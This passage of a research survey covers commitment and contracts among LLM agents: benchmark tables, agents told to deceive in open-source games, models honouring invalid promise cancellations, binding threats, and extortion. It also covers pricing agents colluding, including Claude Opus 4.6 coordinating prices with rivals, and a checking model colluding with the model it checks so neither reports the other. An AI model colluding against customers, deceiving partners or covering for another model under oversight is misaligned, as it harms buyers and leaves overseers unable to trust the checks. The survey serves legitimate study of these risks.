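| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
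| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

Contracts helped GPT-4.1 greatly against Qwen, which kept only 6 of its 133 promises when nothing enforced them. Qwen also gained, because GPT-4.1 could now cooperate without too much risk.

When GPT-4.1 was paired with Haiku, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 81 of 109 and finished 7 to 9 points ahead. Contracts closed that gap but cut the pair's total by 10 to 14 points. An agent that can't tell in advance what kind of partner it has might still want a contract as insurance.

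### Publishing the strategy instead

An agent can also commit itself by publishing the program that will act for it. The theory of program equilibrium assumes that programs can read and use each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

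They then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents play ten-round games through programs the agents wrote. Each program received the opponent's code, and after every game the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some simply to maximise it, and some to use deception where it helped.

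The deceptive agents tried misleading code but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two types. In a simulation where owners copy the agents that earn most, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a second game, players collected coins on a grid, and a player lost 2 points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's colour. Purely selfish agents took over the population in this game.

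These results are weaker evidence about commitment than the design suggests. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first game, and later versions relied mainly on the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs no access to anyone's code. The experiment also used one model and two games.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain language instead of code. In an earlier tournament, programs could read each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. In Glass's version, one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and carried out the decision. Of nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping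 the whole sum came last.

When two copies of the winning strategy meet, their rules allow them either to both share or to both take. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in "I will do whatever you do". Claude chose sharing. The payoffs made this an easy test for cooperation, since a share was worth about five times as much to the agent receiving it as to the agent giving it. And because one neutral model carried out every strategy, nobody could publish one strategy and follow another.

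### Who can cancel a promise?

Players in CT-Bench can't cancel or renegotiate a contract. Outside a game, an enforcer often has to establish whether a promise still stands, and Wei and colleagues' experiments with a team assistant suggest that language models are poor at this. The models dropped promises on a colleague's word and also revived promises they no longer owed. When Alice, a team member, had cancelled her request and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs. Only GPT-6.1 Sol mostly refused, going ahead in 8%.

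Smaller models also lost track of valid cancellations. In 69% of runs, Qwen3.5-9B carried out a request that Alice had cancelled, typically a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation. Letting the smaller models reason first reduced this error but made them more likely to drop a promise when someone with no right to cancel it tried to do so.

Keeping a written record wasn't enough to solve the problem. When models kept their own list of promises, they recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and most then acted on the list. A list supplied by the researchers, which showed whom each promise was owed to but not whether that person had cancelled it, made three of four models more likely to carry out cancelled promises. When models kept their own list and also had a rule about who may cancel, the share of invalid cancellations recorded as valid fell to 1% for Qwen3.8-27B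 and 0% for GPT-6 Luna, but was still 68% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat. An agent dealing with a rival might easily escape a contract by falsely claiming it had been cancelled, and would face no penalty if the enforcer believed the claim. A contract should therefore name who can release each party, and the enforcer should log every change and who made it.

### Lopsided terms

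A contract that works as written can still be unfair. On the CT-Bench boards where only Red can finish alone, points contracts transferred points in only one direction in 39% of cases. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74%.

In one published negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, the stronger player opened by demanding all 20 points in return for a single chip. The weaker player offered 5, and they settled on 18, with no points going the other way. If both then take six-move routes, the stronger player gets 83 points instead of at most 70 on its own, and the weaker player gets 57 instead of 0. Both are better off than with no deal, so any complaint is about how they split the gain.

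That is a fair defence of a single contract, but an owner whose agent bargains badly would lose out repeatedly. The player that opened the negotiation got around 60% of the points even on boards where neither side was stronger. On boards where Red was stronger, a take-it-or-leave-it offer from Red was associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

How evenly a contract treats the two players depends partly on its design and on what the agents can see. Tile contracts gave both players the same number of tiles in 49% of cases, even on the unequal boards. When GPT-4.1 agents couldn't see each other's chips and routes, the stronger player's average net gain from a points contract fell from 12.9 points to 5.1.

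Tile contracts had the opposite problem. They raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both players did better than they would have alone in only 6% of these games. A better negotiator in the stronger position might refuse to sign.

### Binding threats

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) pointed out that commitment makes threats as well as promises credible. Suppose agent A threatens to spend 1 point to destroy 3 of agent B's points unless B gives it 2. B can normally ignore the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out. If A has bound itself to carry it out, B is better off giving up 2 points than losing 3. B could protect itself by committing first never to give in. But if both commit at the same time, A loses 1 point and B loses 3.

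*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that differences between assistants could lead to an arms race over such commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that even an honest promise can aid extortion, since ransomware victims have more reason to pay a hacker who can commit to restoring their data. It also notes that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over control.

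Defenders of contracts can reply that an enforcer that requires both signatures would not support A's threat, because B would never sign it. Geffner and colleagues' work on one-sided promises points to the same safeguard. That requirement fails if A can find a device that needs no consent, such as a program that nobody can stop once it is running.

Another defence is to make threats harmless instead of trying to prevent them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can make his agent react to a threat to burn $100 just as it would react to the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as effective, but does Bob no damage if she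 carries it out.

The researchers tested four ways of building this into language-model agents, using 101 scenarios. In one, a first call to the model checks whether the threat is a harmless substitute. A second rewrites it as the real threat, and a third receives only the rewritten version and decides whether to give in. This three-step method worked about as well as fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and both matched the agent's normal reactions far better than a simple prompt did. It also had the fewest side effects of the four.

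Bob's agent still gives in as often as before, so this protects Bob only when the agent refuses. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burned money, and this version gives her no positive reason to choose the harmless threat.

### Collusion against outsiders

A binding contract would have kept Sol from breaking the vending-machine agents' price deal, but that would have hurt their customers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites another case, a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked".

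Sellers can also end up with high prices without making a deal. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated an experiment in which two GPT-4 sellers had charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 and ran each market for 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the prompt warned against undermining profitability, but in only 29% when it mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales.

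However, high prices don't prove a cartel exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a market partway through, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared the rival's reactions in the two versions. Only one of nine prompted pricing agents punished the cut. Most of the others that charged cartel-like prices followed fixed rules that ignored the market, so a competitor could have undercut them without retaliation.

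Training can teach enforcement, but not reliably. After practising against a rival that kept undercutting it, the small model Qwen3-0.6B learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable for a copy of itself. When the model practised against a rival that copied its prices, it learned to keep prices high but never learned to punish undercutting.

This is mildly reassuring about today's agents, but it makes binding contracts look riskier, because contracts would supply the enforcement that most of these agents lack. Defenders of contracts can answer that a written contract is easier to detect than an unspoken understanding, and that an escrow holder could refuse to enforce price-fixing, as courts generally do. But agents that want a cartel could look for an enforcer that doesn't check what a contract is for.

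Regulators would also have tools that don't require finding a contract. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't eliminate the problem. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller worked best. Garra calls the evidence preliminary because it comes from one model in one simple market.

Collusion could also undermine the supervision of AI systems. Developers sometimes have one model check another, and both models may gain if neither reports the other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation is the bad outcome. They varied how much eight simple programs could learn about each other, and more knowledge generally led to more cooperation. They conclude that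 designers of such checks should control what the agents know about one another. This conflicts with the needs of trading agents, which can rely on a partner's commitment only if they can see it.
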